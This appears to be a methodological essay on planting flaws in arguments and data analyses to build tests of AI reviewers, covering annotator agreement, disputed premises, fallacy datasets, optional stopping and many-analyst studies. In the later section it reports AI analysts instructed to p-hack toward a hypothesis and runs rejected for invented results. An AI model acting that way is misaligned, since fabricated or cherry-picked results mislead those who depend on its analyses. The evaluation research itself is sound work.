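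Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts and an average share $q$ of "valid" answers,

$$P_e = 2q(1-q) = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.84 - 0.18}{1 - 0.18} \approx 0.80.$$

The same 100 verdicts now look very consistent. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that "chance" agreement always comes from a model of how judges would answer, not from observation, and cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes that model. Planters shouldn't just pick the more flattering figure. They can print the four numbers in the table so that readers can calculate either one.

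No agreement statistic shows that the judges are right. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, notes that judges can agree because their instructions are too simple or biased, and that experts with similar backgrounds may share the same blind spots. Two statisticians might both reject the median only because they learned from the same textbook. James also recommends reporting a confidence interval, which is especially important when the judges have rejected only a few edits.

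### Discarding the edits that judges dispute

When judges disagree about an edit, the simplest response is to discard it. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, made this a rule when they built SummEdits, a test of whether language models detect factual errors in summaries. They had reason to distrust earlier human labels. In an existing dataset, GPT-4 flagged errors in 101 summaries that people had marked as accurate. An annotator checked its explanations and found that 80 identified at least one real error.

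For SummEdits, an annotator first read a document and confirmed that a short summary of it was accurate and well written. ChatGPT then made many small edits to the summary, and the same annotator marked each edited summary as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline. "Borderline" meant that the edit made the summary unclear or left its accuracy open to interpretation. Laban and colleagues told annotators to use this label whenever they were unsure, and discarded every edited summary that received it, about 6% of the total.

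The procedure was cheap because the annotator read each document once and then judged many edits to its summary. The 6,348 edited summaries, covering sources from news articles to Shakespeare plays, cost about $3,000. Agreement was also high, with kappa averaging 0.82 across all three labels and rising to 0.92 after the researchers removed any edit that an annotator had called borderline. Some of that rise is automatic because the rule removes cases on which the annotators had disagreed.

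SummEdits uses a different standard from *Tampered ML*, because an edited summary has to match its document whether or not the original summary did. The researchers therefore had to verify the original summaries, and they rejected 42% of them. But SummEdits offers some evidence that comparison makes judging easier. GPT-4 scored 82.4% when it saw only the document and the edited summary, and 88.9% when it also saw the original summary. People scored 90.9%.

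Discarding 6% of the edits loses little when a document can settle most questions. The loss is larger for judgements about method, and it falls mainly on the difficult edits. If *Tampered ML* kept only pairs that judges accept, it would lose about 34% of those that all three models missed but only 7% of those that at least two models solved. The hardest group's share of the set would fall from 16% to 12%. Many of those pairs should be discarded, but judges also hesitate when a flaw is real but subtle. If the researchers had discarded every pair on which the judge's blind choice disagreed with the flaw record, they would have lost 52 pairs that judges later accepted, many of which probably contained the sort of flaw that people most need an AI reviewer to catch.

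The result is a test on which judges agree and reviewers do well, but it may reveal little about the disputed cases where people want a reviewer's help. The loss would be greater for work in which experts can't agree on what counts as a fallacy.

### Keeping the disagreement or resolving it

A planter can instead keep doubtful edits as a separate class, so that a reviewer who objects to one earns neither credit nor a penalty. The auditor in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* put five of 40 edits in such a class. Counting those five as flaws would raise the validity rate from 82.5% to 95%. For the pairs that people judged in *Tampered ML*, counting the doubtful cases as flaws would raise it from 79% to 92%. Reporting both rates shows how much the result depends on how the planter treats doubtful cases.

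Another option is to weight each edit by the share of judges who call it a flaw. If $w_i$ is that share for edit $i$, and $d_i$ is 1 when the reviewer finds the edit and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{weighted detection rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose five judges look at the four edits to the tutoring report. All five call the teachers' choice a flaw, two object to the median, and nobody objects to the other two. A reviewer that finds only the teachers' choice scores $1/1.4$, or 71%, instead of 25%. It still loses points for not objecting to the median, though many statisticians wouldn't object either.

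James describes a similar practice in language research, where researchers keep all the answers instead of choosing one as correct. Weighting needs several judges for every edit, which is expensive when the judges are specialists. It also treats different kinds of disagreement alike. If two of five judges object to an edit, they may have a preference the others don't share, or they may be the only ones who saw a serious mistake.

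When judges disagree, their written reasons or a discussion can show whether one of them overlooked a sentence or they value different things. A colleague can point out an overlooked sentence, which gives the judge who missed it a good reason to change their mind. But if the judges value different things, discussion may only show who argues better.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) combined discussion with discarding less confident judgements in *TASTE*, which tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. Estimated human agreement on these pairs was 77%, and Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

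People would probably agree more often about a single edit than about whole proposals, which differ in many ways. But discussion and strict selection still left a good deal of disagreement about the proposals. Planters who have judges discuss their verdicts should keep the verdicts from before and after the discussion, and the reason for each change, so that readers can see whether a judge noticed something new or just gave in to the others.

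## Planting flaws in arguments whose premises are disputed

Philosophers and politicians often argue from premises that their opponents reject and that no document or experiment is likely to prove or disprove. A planter who edits such an argument can't call the result flawed just because its conclusion is doubtful, since the original's conclusion was equally doubtful. Judges who disagree about the conclusion may still agree that an edit made the argument worse, but this depends on which part of the argument the planter damages.

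### Premises, steps and presentation

A short argument for lowering the voting age might read: "Sixteen-year-olds who work pay income tax. Anyone who pays income tax should have a say in how the government spends it. So sixteen-year-olds who work should have the vote." A critic can attack a premise, for example by denying that paying tax entitles anyone to a say. A critic who accepts both premises can still attack the step to the conclusion, because a youth council could give working teenagers a say without the vote. If the writer had added that only people who despise the young could disagree, a critic could also object to the presentation, though the insult would not change the quality of the reasoning.

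The philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, whose 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense* helped to establish the study of everyday reasoning, judge an argument by whether its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Only relevance and sufficiency concern the step from the premises to the conclusion.

Presentation should be treated separately because it affects how well people notice other faults. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) made small edits that added emotional wording to fallacious arguments, and found that this made people worse at detecting the fallacies. A planter who breaks a step in the argument should therefore leave the tone unchanged.

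### Why a disputed premise makes a poor flaw

Suppose a planter believes that sixteen-year-olds are bad judges of economic policy. The planter adds the premise that they judge it as well as adults, and records this as a false claim. A reviewer who thinks the premise is true will not flag it and will lose a point, while one who shares the planter's opinion will gain a point. The detection rate then partly measures how often the reviewer agrees with the planter about politics.

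Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) met this problem when they rated critiques of philosophical and political arguments for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. If an argument depends on a contentious view, such as that God exists, and a critique denies that view, the raters have to take a side before they can decide how strong the critique is. The rating of a less direct critique can also depend on what the rater already believes. One argument in the dataset compares selecting an embryo that will be deaf with deafening a newborn baby. The critique is that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person. Many people find this view intuitive, but it faces well-known objections, and the raters didn't always agree on how much to count those objections against the critique.

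A false premise can still be a good planted flaw if the reviewer can check it. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which tests whether simulated US Supreme Court justices challenge bad arguments, had GPT-4o write lawyers' answers containing ten types of error. Some misstated facts or legal precedents, and others were errors of reasoning, such as treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Reviewers can check many factual claims against the court record, but they have no similar record for checking the premise that taxpayers deserve a vote.

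The planter can also put the flaw in the author's reasons for a disputed premise. If the author cites a test in which teenagers and adults answered the same economics questions, the planter could change the description of the test so that only teenagers took it. The comparison with adults would then be unsupported, whatever the judges think of teenagers.

That edit breaks a step. A conclusion follows strictly from its premises if no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. People can look for such a situation without agreeing on what the world is like, so supporters and opponents of letting sixteen-year-olds vote can agree on whether an argument for it is valid.

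Judges may find it difficult to separate an argument's logic from their beliefs about its claims. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people called short, invalid arguments valid about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. People planting flaws should therefore ask judges to describe a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't, instead of asking only whether the argument seems sound.

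### Six edits that break a step

| Edit | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| A word changes its meaning | "Many sixteen-year-olds are responsible people. Responsible people should have the vote. So many sixteen-year-olds should have the vote." | "Many sixteen-year-olds are responsible for younger siblings. Responsible people should have the vote. So many sixteen-year-olds should have the vote." |
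| "Every" and "some" change places | "There is some law that affects every sixteen-year-old. So there is a law that concerns them all." | "For every sixteen-year-old, there is some law that affects them. So there is a law that concerns them all." |
| A premise assumes the conclusion | "Sixteen-year-olds can compare the parties' policies. Anyone who can do that should have the vote. So sixteen-year-olds should have the vote." | "Sixteen-year-olds are among the people who ought to have the vote. So sixteen-year-olds should have the vote." |
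| A condition disappears | "Anyone who pays income tax should have the vote. Sixteen-year-olds who work pay it. So sixteen-year-olds who work should have the vote." | "Anyone who pays income tax should have the vote. Sixteen-year-olds who work pay it. So sixteen-year-olds should have the vote." |
| The conclusion becomes too strong | "In one town's trial, most sixteen-year-olds voted. So sixteen-year-olds in similar towns may want to vote." | "In one town's trial, most sixteen-year-olds voted. So most sixteen-year-olds in the country will vote." |
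| The author misreports an opponent | "Our opponents say that sixteen-year-olds know too little. But we let adults vote however little they know." | "Our opponents say that sixteen-year-olds don't matter. But everyone matters." |

The change to "every" and "some" is easy to miss because the wording stays almost the same. The new premise would be true even if each teenager were affected by a different law, so it can't establish that one law concerns them all. The conclusion is probably true anyway, and Evans's participants did badly in that situation.

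A circular argument is logically valid, because its premise can't be true unless its conclusion is true. But anyone who doubts the conclusion has the same reason to doubt the premise. Judges who look only for a case with true premises and a false conclusion will miss this flaw, so planters also have to ask whether the premise gives a doubter any independent reason to accept the conclusion.

Misreporting an opponent's view is a flaw in presentation, but here it also damages the reasoning, because the author's reply no longer answers the real objection. A reviewer can detect this only with access to the opponent's actual view, so the planter could quote that view earlier in the essay.

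### A charitable reader supplies the missing premise

The main objection to this is that readers normally supply premises that an argument leaves out. In the example about siblings, a charitable reader may assume that people who look after younger children tend to be sensible. With that premise added, the argument works again. If readers can always do this, a step that seems broken is only missing a premise, and the planter has recorded a flaw that isn't there.

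Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes two views of enthymemes. On the older view, which goes back to Aristotle, an enthymeme is an incomplete deduction that becomes valid when the reader adds the missing part. On the later view, it is defeasible, meaning it holds unless there is evidence to the contrary.

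The deductive view makes repair too easy. Let $P$ be the premises the author wrote and $c$ the conclusion. Then

$$P \cup \{\text{if } P \text{, then } c\} \models c,$$

where $\models$ means that the conclusion follows. Adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid, including a terrible one. In an earlier paper, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), Pastor and Oostdijk therefore treat validity only as a check that a reconstruction is complete. What a reader may add has to come from a recognised pattern of everyday argument.

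An argument may still be flawed after a permitted addition. Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of a tweet by someone who doesn't want a COVID vaccine because they would like to have babies one day. Adding the missing premise, that the vaccine causes infertility, completes the argument and shows what is wrong with it.

So reading an argument charitably can move a flaw from the step into a premise instead of removing it. Whether looking after siblings makes teenagers sensible is a matter of opinion, so the repaired argument has a disputed premise, which is the kind of flaw the planter was trying to avoid.

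Different readers also make different repairs. Pastor and Oostdijk had five people read each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, and readers often disagreed about whether a controversial premise or conclusion was missing. In 502 of the tweets, a majority found one missing. Tweets are short and lack context, so people may agree more often about a full essay. AI reviewers may make repairs too. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) prompts a language model to write premises that connect a stated reason to a claim, and a model that can do this on request might also do it while reviewing without saying so.

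### Arguments that hold only for the most part

If every unstated premise counted as a flaw, almost all ordinary arguments would be flawed. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described how a warrant, a general rule that people often leave unstated, connects data to a claim. The claim may have a qualifier such as "presumably", and exceptions may defeat it. "Rain is forecast, so take an umbrella" relies on the warrant that forecasts are usually right. The argument isn't deductively valid, but there is nothing wrong with it unless, for example, the forecast is for another town.

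For arguments like this, the planter has to introduce an exception that the original excluded. Douglas Walton catalogued more than sixty common patterns of argument and gave each one a list of critical questions for judging arguments of that kind. For an appeal to an expert, these include whether the person is a genuine expert and whether the subject is within their field. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an argument about climate change that is sound if it cites a climatologist but fallacious if it cites a talk-show host. Both versions follow the same pattern, so whether the argument is fallacious depends on the context.

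A planter could make this substitution, but the resulting test can be misleading. Singh and colleagues found that collections of fallacies contain hardly any sound arguments with the same patterns as the fallacies. Two annotators found only three such arguments among 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four collections. A reviewer could therefore score well by objecting to every appeal to an expert.

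To test this, Singh and colleagues used a language model to write sound arguments with the patterns of eight fallacies. A classifier trained on one of the collections flagged 58.9% of them as fallacious, compared with 16.6% of the collection's own non-fallacious comments. Three people who hadn't seen the classifier's answers checked 72 of the new arguments from two collections, and the researchers counted 67 as valid based on their verdicts, so most of these flags were probably wrong. The gap was smaller for Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 37.6% of the new arguments and 24.1% of the non-fallacious comments when it had to name a fallacy. When it only had to say whether there was one, it flagged the new arguments less often than the non-fallacious comments.

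Giving the reviewer both the original argument and the changed version solves this problem. Suppose the original cites a climatologist and the changed version cites a talk-show host instead. A reviewer that objects only to the talk-show host has noticed the edit, while one that objects to both has only recognised an appeal to authority. Objecting to both seems to be a common weakness, at least in older models. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested nine models and found that they missed almost no fallacies but often reported them in sound sentences.

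### Blocking the repair

The planter has to use the argument itself or the instructions to limit what a charitable reviewer may assume, because the reviewer never sees the flaw record. The record should state how a reviewer would likely repair the argument and which sentence rules that repair out.

In the example about siblings, the essay could say a paragraph earlier that looking after children shows nothing about a person's judgement. The repair would then contradict the author. The planter should also put that sentence in the original, where it does no harm, so that its presence doesn't reveal which version is flawed.

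Sometimes the essay needs no extra sentence, because the only premise that would fill the gap in the argument is the one in dispute. For example, an author might argue that sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote because a fair voting law would include them. A reader who adds "fairness requires letting sixteen-year-olds vote" has only restated the conclusion.

A repair that relies on common knowledge is harder to block. An author who writes "Socrates is human, so he will die" doesn't need to mention that humans are mortal, so deleting that premise is harmless unless the task requires a complete formal proof. Planters can give reviewers a list of background facts that reviewers may take for granted. If the missing premise is on the list, or if both sides of the debate would add it without hesitation, the planter should drop the edit.

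### How far people agree about flaws in arguments

The best-known attempt to accommodate disagreement about fallacies is *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 200 short texts. The researchers labelled the texts themselves, discussing each suspected fallacy until they either agreed on one label or decided to allow several. For example, the claim that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one can be labelled either false causality or causal oversimplification. The labelling took 130 person-hours and left 65 passages with at least two acceptable labels, between a quarter and a third of the total depending on which of the paper's counts one uses.

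A passage can have more than one acceptable label, and one of them can be "no fallacy". A reviewer is then not penalized for ignoring the passage or for naming another accepted fallacy.

Helwe and colleagues then asked four other people to label 20 of the texts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the accepted labels, their average score was 0.75 for whether there was a fallacy, 0.35 for which of three broad families it belonged to, and 0.19 for the specific type. When the researchers used each person's answers in turn as the standard for the others, the best score for the specific type was 0.14. Twenty texts is a small sample, but the lower scores for more specific labels are another reason to write the flaw record so that any objection that identifies the problem counts, whatever the reviewer calls it.

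Helwe and colleagues also define a fallacy more strictly than their examples suggest, as an argument whose premises don't entail its conclusion. By that definition, the umbrella argument is a fallacy and circular reasoning isn't, even though they list it as one.

More discussion doesn't remove all disagreement about fallacies. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts marked 20 types of fallacy over several rounds and corrected any slips between rounds. They still disagreed, mainly about which passages contained a fallacy and much less about its type, whereas someone who plants a flaw at least knows where the edit is.

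People who write fallacies on purpose don't always produce the intended one. For *CoCoLoFa* (2024), paid writers produced news comments meant to contain an assigned fallacy, but readers sometimes identified a different one. Singh and colleagues trained their classifier on comments from *CoCoLoFa*. Two experts disagreed about a comment that appealed to what "democracy is about". One called it a fallacy, and the other thought the writer was legitimately explaining what they meant by the word. According to Singh and colleagues, 12 of 237 comments resembled fallacies but were valid.

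A judge's own opinions also have a large effect on how they rate flawed arguments. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. Half of the fallacies supported a proposal and half opposed one. They told participants to be objective and consider only how well each argument justified its claim. Even so, the more participants favoured a proposal, the worse they rated the fallacies against it, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.61. They also gave higher ratings to fallacies on their own side, but these correlations were weaker, between 0.16 and 0.38.

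Some of this may be reasonable disagreement about premises. One of the 50 fallacious arguments is that cannabis should be legal because many users of harder drugs would switch to it. If they would, that's a fairly good reason to legalize it. The argument includes no evidence for this prediction, but a participant who already believed it could rate the argument highly without making a logical error. Marin and colleagues asked only for a rating, so their results can't distinguish biased judgment of the inference from disagreement about the facts.

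Experts who rate critiques instead of conclusions seem to do better. Cooper and colleagues scored each critique on several measures, including how central its target was to the argument and how far it refuted that target. To test the method, four researchers independently rated 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences in seven or eight hours of meetings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

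Afterwards, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed about its strength. Planters need this kind of agreement, but this is only one case, and the raters were colleagues who often worked on the same questions. They think different raters might have disagreed more.

Such judgements can be precise. One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall score between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Dahlia believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a critique that makes the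 same objection to the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. The flaw record for an argument like this has to name the exact premise or step, because an objection to the wrong one can sound just as clever.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings it has to match are inconsistent.

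### A five-step argument about God

The following argument is a short version of one that the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg developed in the 1990s. Philosophers strongly dispute its premises, but each conclusion follows from the lines before it.

| Line | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If God exists, God is perfectly loving. | Same |
| 2 | If a perfectly loving God exists, everyone who is open to believing in God believes. | Same |
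| 3 | Some people who are open to believing in God do not believe. | Some people do not believe in God. |
| 4 | So no perfectly loving God exists. (From 2 and 3) | Same |
| 5 | So God does not exist. (From 1 and 4) | Same |

Both versions begin with the sentence "This argument assumes nothing about God or believers except lines 1 to 3."

Here $L$ means "a perfectly loving God exists", $O(x)$ means "$x$ is open to belief" and $B(x)$ means "$x$ believes". In the original, line 2 is $L \rightarrow \forall x\,(O(x) \rightarrow B(x))$ and line 3 is $\exists x\,(O(x) \land \neg B(x))$. If line 3 is true, somebody is open to belief and doesn't believe, so the second half of line 2 is false and $L$ must be false too. The changed line 3 is only $\exists x\,\neg B(x)$. In a world with a perfectly loving God and a single unbeliever, who refuses to consider the question, lines 1, 2 and 3 are true but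 line 4 is false.

The edit makes line 3 more believable, because nobody denies that some people don't believe in God. A reviewer who checks each premise separately might therefore prefer the edited version. A charitable reader would want to add that some unbelievers are open to belief, but the opening sentence rules this out.

To check whether this is a flaw for everyone, a planter could use a both-sides test. This is a proposal, not an established method:

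1. Find at least one informed person who accepts the conclusion and one who rejects it, and ask both to grant the premises for the sake of argument.
2. Show them the two versions in random order, without the flaw record, and ask which gives better support for the conclusion and why.
3. Show them the record. Ask each to describe a case in which the changed premises are true and the conclusion is false, then to try to repair the argument using only what the text allows. If the recorded flaw is circularity, ask instead whether the premise would give a doubter an independent reason.
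4. Keep the edit only if both sides say that the original step works, that the changed step fails, and that it fails for the same reason.

An atheist and a believer should both be able to describe the lone unbeliever, so this edit would probably pass. If the planter had instead changed line 3 to "Most people who are open to believing in God do not believe," line 4 would still follow, so the edit would fail the test. The atheist might call the new line an exaggeration, and the believer might reply that line 3 was already false.

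Suppose the planter had left line 3 alone and changed line 2 to say that everyone who is open to belief "eventually believes". The believer could object that people who don't believe now may believe later. The atheist might read "do not believe" as "never believe" and see no gap. The planter could make the edit usable by writing "do not yet believe" in line 3 of both versions, but would then need to recheck the original step.

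Marin and colleagues' results suggest why the test needs people from both sides. A panel of only atheists might accept the changed argument because they like its conclusion, and a panel of only believers might reject the original too. Informed opponents may be hard to find for less familiar questions, and many debates have more than two sides.

The test also excludes edits to arguments that rely on intuition. One critique in Cooper and colleagues' dataset includes the claim that a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Four raters gave the critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussion because they differed about how compelling the example was. If a planter made the comparison less apt, supporters and opponents might never agree on how much the edit had weakened the argument.

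## Planting flaws in data analyses and research reports

Judges assessing an argument about God or the voting age have only its text. A data analysis turns data into an answer, usually through a computer program, so a planter can also run the original and the changed version and compare the answers.

A data analysis can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) had AI systems write programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Under the best of four conditions, 18 of the 87 programs that ran gave a wrong answer. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes similar mistakes in real projects. One disease model treated a count of recoveries as new infections, and code in another case assumed 365 trading days a year instead of about 252. Mistakes like these are good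 patterns for planted flaws because people really make them and they don't make the program crash.

### Running both versions

The simplest check is to run the original and edited analyses on the same data. The planter keeps everything else the same, including any random numbers the program uses, so that only the edit can cause a difference. Comparing the results shows whether the edit changed the answer and by how much.

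A change in the answer doesn't show which answer is better. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI systems, found answer keys that depended on choices not stated in the tasks. One task was to compare patients with healthy controls, but the program behind the answer key also adjusted for sex. If a planter deleted that adjustment, the answer could change, but the program would then follow the task as written, so the edit might accidentally repair the analysis.

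For the other check, the planter writes a program that simulates data with a known truth, such as 400 imaginary pupils whose scores don't depend on tutoring. The planter then runs both versions of the analysis on thousands of these datasets and counts how often each gives a wrong answer. Unlike the first check, this can show that the changed procedure is worse.

The planter has to decide in advance what counts as an error in the analysis. It might be reporting an effect that doesn't exist, giving estimates that are too high on average, or giving a margin of error that excludes the true value too often. An edit can make one of these errors much worse without changing another.

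### Testing after every batch

Suppose the test scores in the tutoring trial arrive in ten batches of 40 pupils, with half of each batch tutored. The original report says, "We compared the groups once, after all 400 pupils had taken the test." The planter changes this to "We compared the groups after every 40 pupils and stopped as soon as p was below 0.05." The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if tutoring has no effect. Both versions then claim that the method had a 5% risk of finding an effect where there was none.

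Methodologists call the new procedure optional stopping. To see what it does, let $X_i$ be the difference between the groups in batch $i$, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if tutoring does nothing. After $k$ batches, the test statistic is

$$Z_k = \frac{X_1 + \dots + X_k}{\sqrt{k}},$$

and p is below 0.05 when $Z_k$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of crossing one of these lines by luck. The changed procedure reports an effect if any of the ten tests crosses one, and the probability of that is

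$$P\left(\max_{1 \le k \le 10} |Z_k| > 1.96\right) \approx 0.19.$$

Ten independent tests would give a false positive rate of $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The real rate is lower because each test reuses all the data from the one before. It is about 8% with two tests and about 14% with five.

A planter who doesn't want to do the calculation can simulate it in a few lines of code. With 10,000 simulated trials, the margin of error on the 19% is less than one percentage point. For every 1,000 trials in which tutoring has no effect, the two procedures would give roughly these results:

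| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Neither procedure reports an effect | 810 |
| Both report an effect | 50 |
| Only the repeated tests report an effect | 140 |

The repeated tests give the right answer about 81% of the time and agree with the single test about 86% of the time. If the planter had only compared the two answers on one dataset, the edit would probably have looked harmless. The two versions are also likely to agree if tutoring works very well, because both will then detect the effect.

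So a flawed procedure can give the right answer, and a sound one can give the wrong answer, as the single test does in 50 of the 1,000 trials. The flaw record should therefore state whether the edit damaged the procedure, the answer or both. Here the edit made the claim of a 5% false-positive risk wrong, and a reader who relies on that claim will trust the result too much. A reviewer who objects to the repeated testing has found the flaw even if tutoring did raise scores, while one who approves the report after rerunning the analysis and getting the same answer has missed it.

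Repeated testing is acceptable if the researchers use a stricter threshold. Requiring p to be below about 0.01 at each of the ten tests keeps the overall risk near 5%. The planter therefore has to make sure that nothing in the report mentions or suggests a correction. Some statisticians, especially those who use Bayesian methods, argue that the reason for stopping a trial doesn't affect what its data show. They can still agree that this is a flaw, because the report's claim about the false positive rate is wrong.

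Simulation doesn't settle every case as clearly, because the planter has to make up the process that generates the data. For example, whether the median does better than the mean depends on which pupils the simulated tutoring helps. If the planter chooses those pupils without a reason, the dispute about the analysis becomes a dispute about the simulation.

### Many teams, one dataset

Reasonable analyses of the same data can produce very different results. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees, and asked whether dark-skinned players were more likely than light-skinned players to get red cards. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93,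 with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

The teams had used 21 combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Neither their expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the variation in their results. Later researchers were less willing to attribute all of that variation to reasonable choices. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a similar study in epidemiology, cites a reanalysis that found the teams in the football study had interpreted the research question in four ways. It also cites a finding that results were more similar among teams whose peers had more confidence in their methods.

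In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the data supported a hypothesis (an even split would be 50%).

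Both studies used a single complicated dataset, which may have made disagreement more likely. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a broader test, using one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed each claim. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the 504 reanalyses, no clear effect in 24% and the opposite effect in 2%. Their estimates of the effect size varied more. Only 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20.

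AI analysts disagree too, and they are cheap enough to run thousands of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one about red cards. They told every analyst which quantity to estimate, so that results wouldn't differ just because analysts had answered different questions. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The analyses that passed still varied widely, and on a question about television news and political views, they differed even in the direction of the effect.

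### Why the range of answers is a poor test

Since reasonable analyses differ so much, a planter might count an edit as a flaw only if it moves the answer outside the range that reasonable analysts produce. This rule would protect reviewers from losing points over a choice like the median, but it would also exclude some of the worst flaws. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, suggest a related approach for published research, judging a result partly by where it falls among the results that others could reasonably have reported.

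The range is often wide enough to hide a large error. In the red-card study, a planter could double the median estimate, from 1.31 to 2.62, or remove the effect, and the result would still be inside the range.

A dishonest analyst can also deliberately get a biased answer that stays inside the range. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts five different sets of instructions. One told the analyst that the hypothesis was implausible, and another encouraged it to keep trying analyses until it found support, which is known as p-hacking. Analysts with the p-hacking instructions supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those with the sceptical instructions, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the p-hacking runs and 21% of the sceptical ones, but removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap without closing it. Each surviving analysis may look reasonable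 by itself, and an honest analyst could have reported the same answer, but the fault is in how the dishonest analyst chose it.

The range may include outright mistakes. In the brain-scan study, seven teams produced maps for the first hypothesis that were negatively correlated with those of most other teams. At least four of the seven had used a model that didn't properly separate the effect of a possible gain from the brain's general response to the task. Yet at least five of the seven reported no significant result for that hypothesis, as did most teams, so their errors didn't show in the yes-or-no answers. Aczel and colleagues also acknowledge that weak analysis by the reanalysts or the original researchers may explain some of the differences they found.

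Removing the bad analyses first would help, but it is hard. According to the epidemiology study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a study of immigration data, could not trace about 95% of the variation in results to any identifiable decision.

A small number of analysts causes the opposite problem, because the range is then too narrow. Suppose $n$ analysts have produced estimates and another equally competent analyst joins them. If no two estimates are the same, the newcomer's is equally likely to take any place in the order from lowest to highest, so

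$$P(\text{new estimate falls outside the range}) = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

With five analysts this is 33%, and with 29 it is about 7%. A planter who set the range from five reanalyses would call a third of good alternatives flaws. AI analysts make a larger group affordable, but they shouldn't all be copies of one model. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about a stock-market fund, found that each model tended to use particular measures and that much of the disagreement was between models.

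The range is still useful as a warning. If an edit changes the answer by less than reasonable analysts differ, the change is not evidence of a flaw, and the planter needs another reason to call the edit a flaw. Simulation can supply that reason, as it does for the repeated tests. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend checking analysis methods on simulated data for much the same purpose. Teams may still disagree about simulated data, as they did in *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, another brain-scan study, but the organisers know the right answer and can see which teams missed it.

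### Flaws in notebooks and project files

Analysts often work in notebooks, documents that combine code, its results and commentary. A flaw in a notebook needs more care than one in a report because each result depends on the code above it. If a planter changes the code near the top to remove 30 pupils, every later table will still include them until the planter reruns the code. The planter then has to update any commentary that quotes an old number, as in an edited report.

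*Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) used a language model to plant errors in data-analysis code. Some errors stop the program, so a planter can confirm them by running it. Others are logic errors, which let the program finish with a misleading result. The instructions required errors to suit the contents of the data file. A separate instruction for checking errors called for an explanation of how each one would affect the results, which would also be useful in a flaw record.

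*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) planted flaws in projects by "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write papers about them. One flaw was data leakage. A model should be trained on one set of examples and tested on another, but the researchers changed the code so that the training set included the test examples, and changed the experiment logs to match. For each of four types of flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, and compared auditors who saw only the finished paper with auditors who also saw the logs and code.

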